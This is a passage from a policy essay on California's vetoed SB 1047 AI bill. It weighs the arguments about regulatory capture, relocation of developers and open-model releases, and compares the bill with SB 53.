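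Some opponents of SB 1047 also disliked this argument. Air Street Press' *California’s AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, which criticizes an early draft as badly written and harmful to open source, calls regulatory capture a "loser argument", partly because legislators don't like to hear that their allies have duped them. It also says that the big technology companies had not lobbied for this bill and had largely failed to shape other laws that affected them. Its example is the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which may have given them some advantage over smaller rivals but they would have blocked if they could.

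The same article describes how a large company might have abused the early draft, which also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A big developer could have used that much computation to train a deliberately poor model, lowering the performance standard and bringing smaller competitors under the law. This would have been expensive, and the final text ruled it out by dropping the performance test.

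### Relocation and the evidence since the veto

In its letter, a16z predicted that SB 1047 would push companies out of California. It cited Tesla's move to Texas and the loss of technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023, neither of which shows much about AI regulation. Wiener had already argued in the July letter that people had wrongly predicted the same about the state's privacy law, and that leaving would not help because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. The firm replied, correctly, that the bill contained no such wording, and the final text doesn't either. A court might well have applied the law to an outside company that released models to Californians, but the law's duties before training would have been harder to enforce against a developer in Texas.

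A company can also stay where it is and withhold its products. Representative Zoe Lofgren noted in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that Meta had decided not to release advanced multimodal models in Europe because of European rules. This is better evidence than office moves because it concerns a release decision by a leading developer of open models. But Meta was withholding models from one region. Withholding them from its home state would have been more awkward, and the European decision doesn't show that Meta would have stopped open releases everywhere.

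Ion Stoica predicted in August 2024 that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. According to The Markup, three of the top six open models were already Chinese. Chinese open models have since taken the lead even though the bill did not become law, so it was not needed for that result, though it might still have affected American developers.

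Alexander had offered to bet that, if the bill passed, no big AI company would leave California, Meta would keep releasing open models in the near term, and companies would not report spending a large part of their budgets on compliance. The bill was vetoed, so these predictions were not tested.

SB 1047 never took effect, and SB 53 is a poor guide to what it would have done. A California State Assembly analysis notes that SB 53 did not prescribe any standards for the safety protocols it required large developers to publish. If developers stay in California and keep releasing open models under SB 53, that is weak evidence about SB 1047, which would have forbidden some releases and penalized failures of reasonable care. It would be more informative if developers left or faced high compliance costs under SB 53, because SB 1047 would probably have cost the same companies more.
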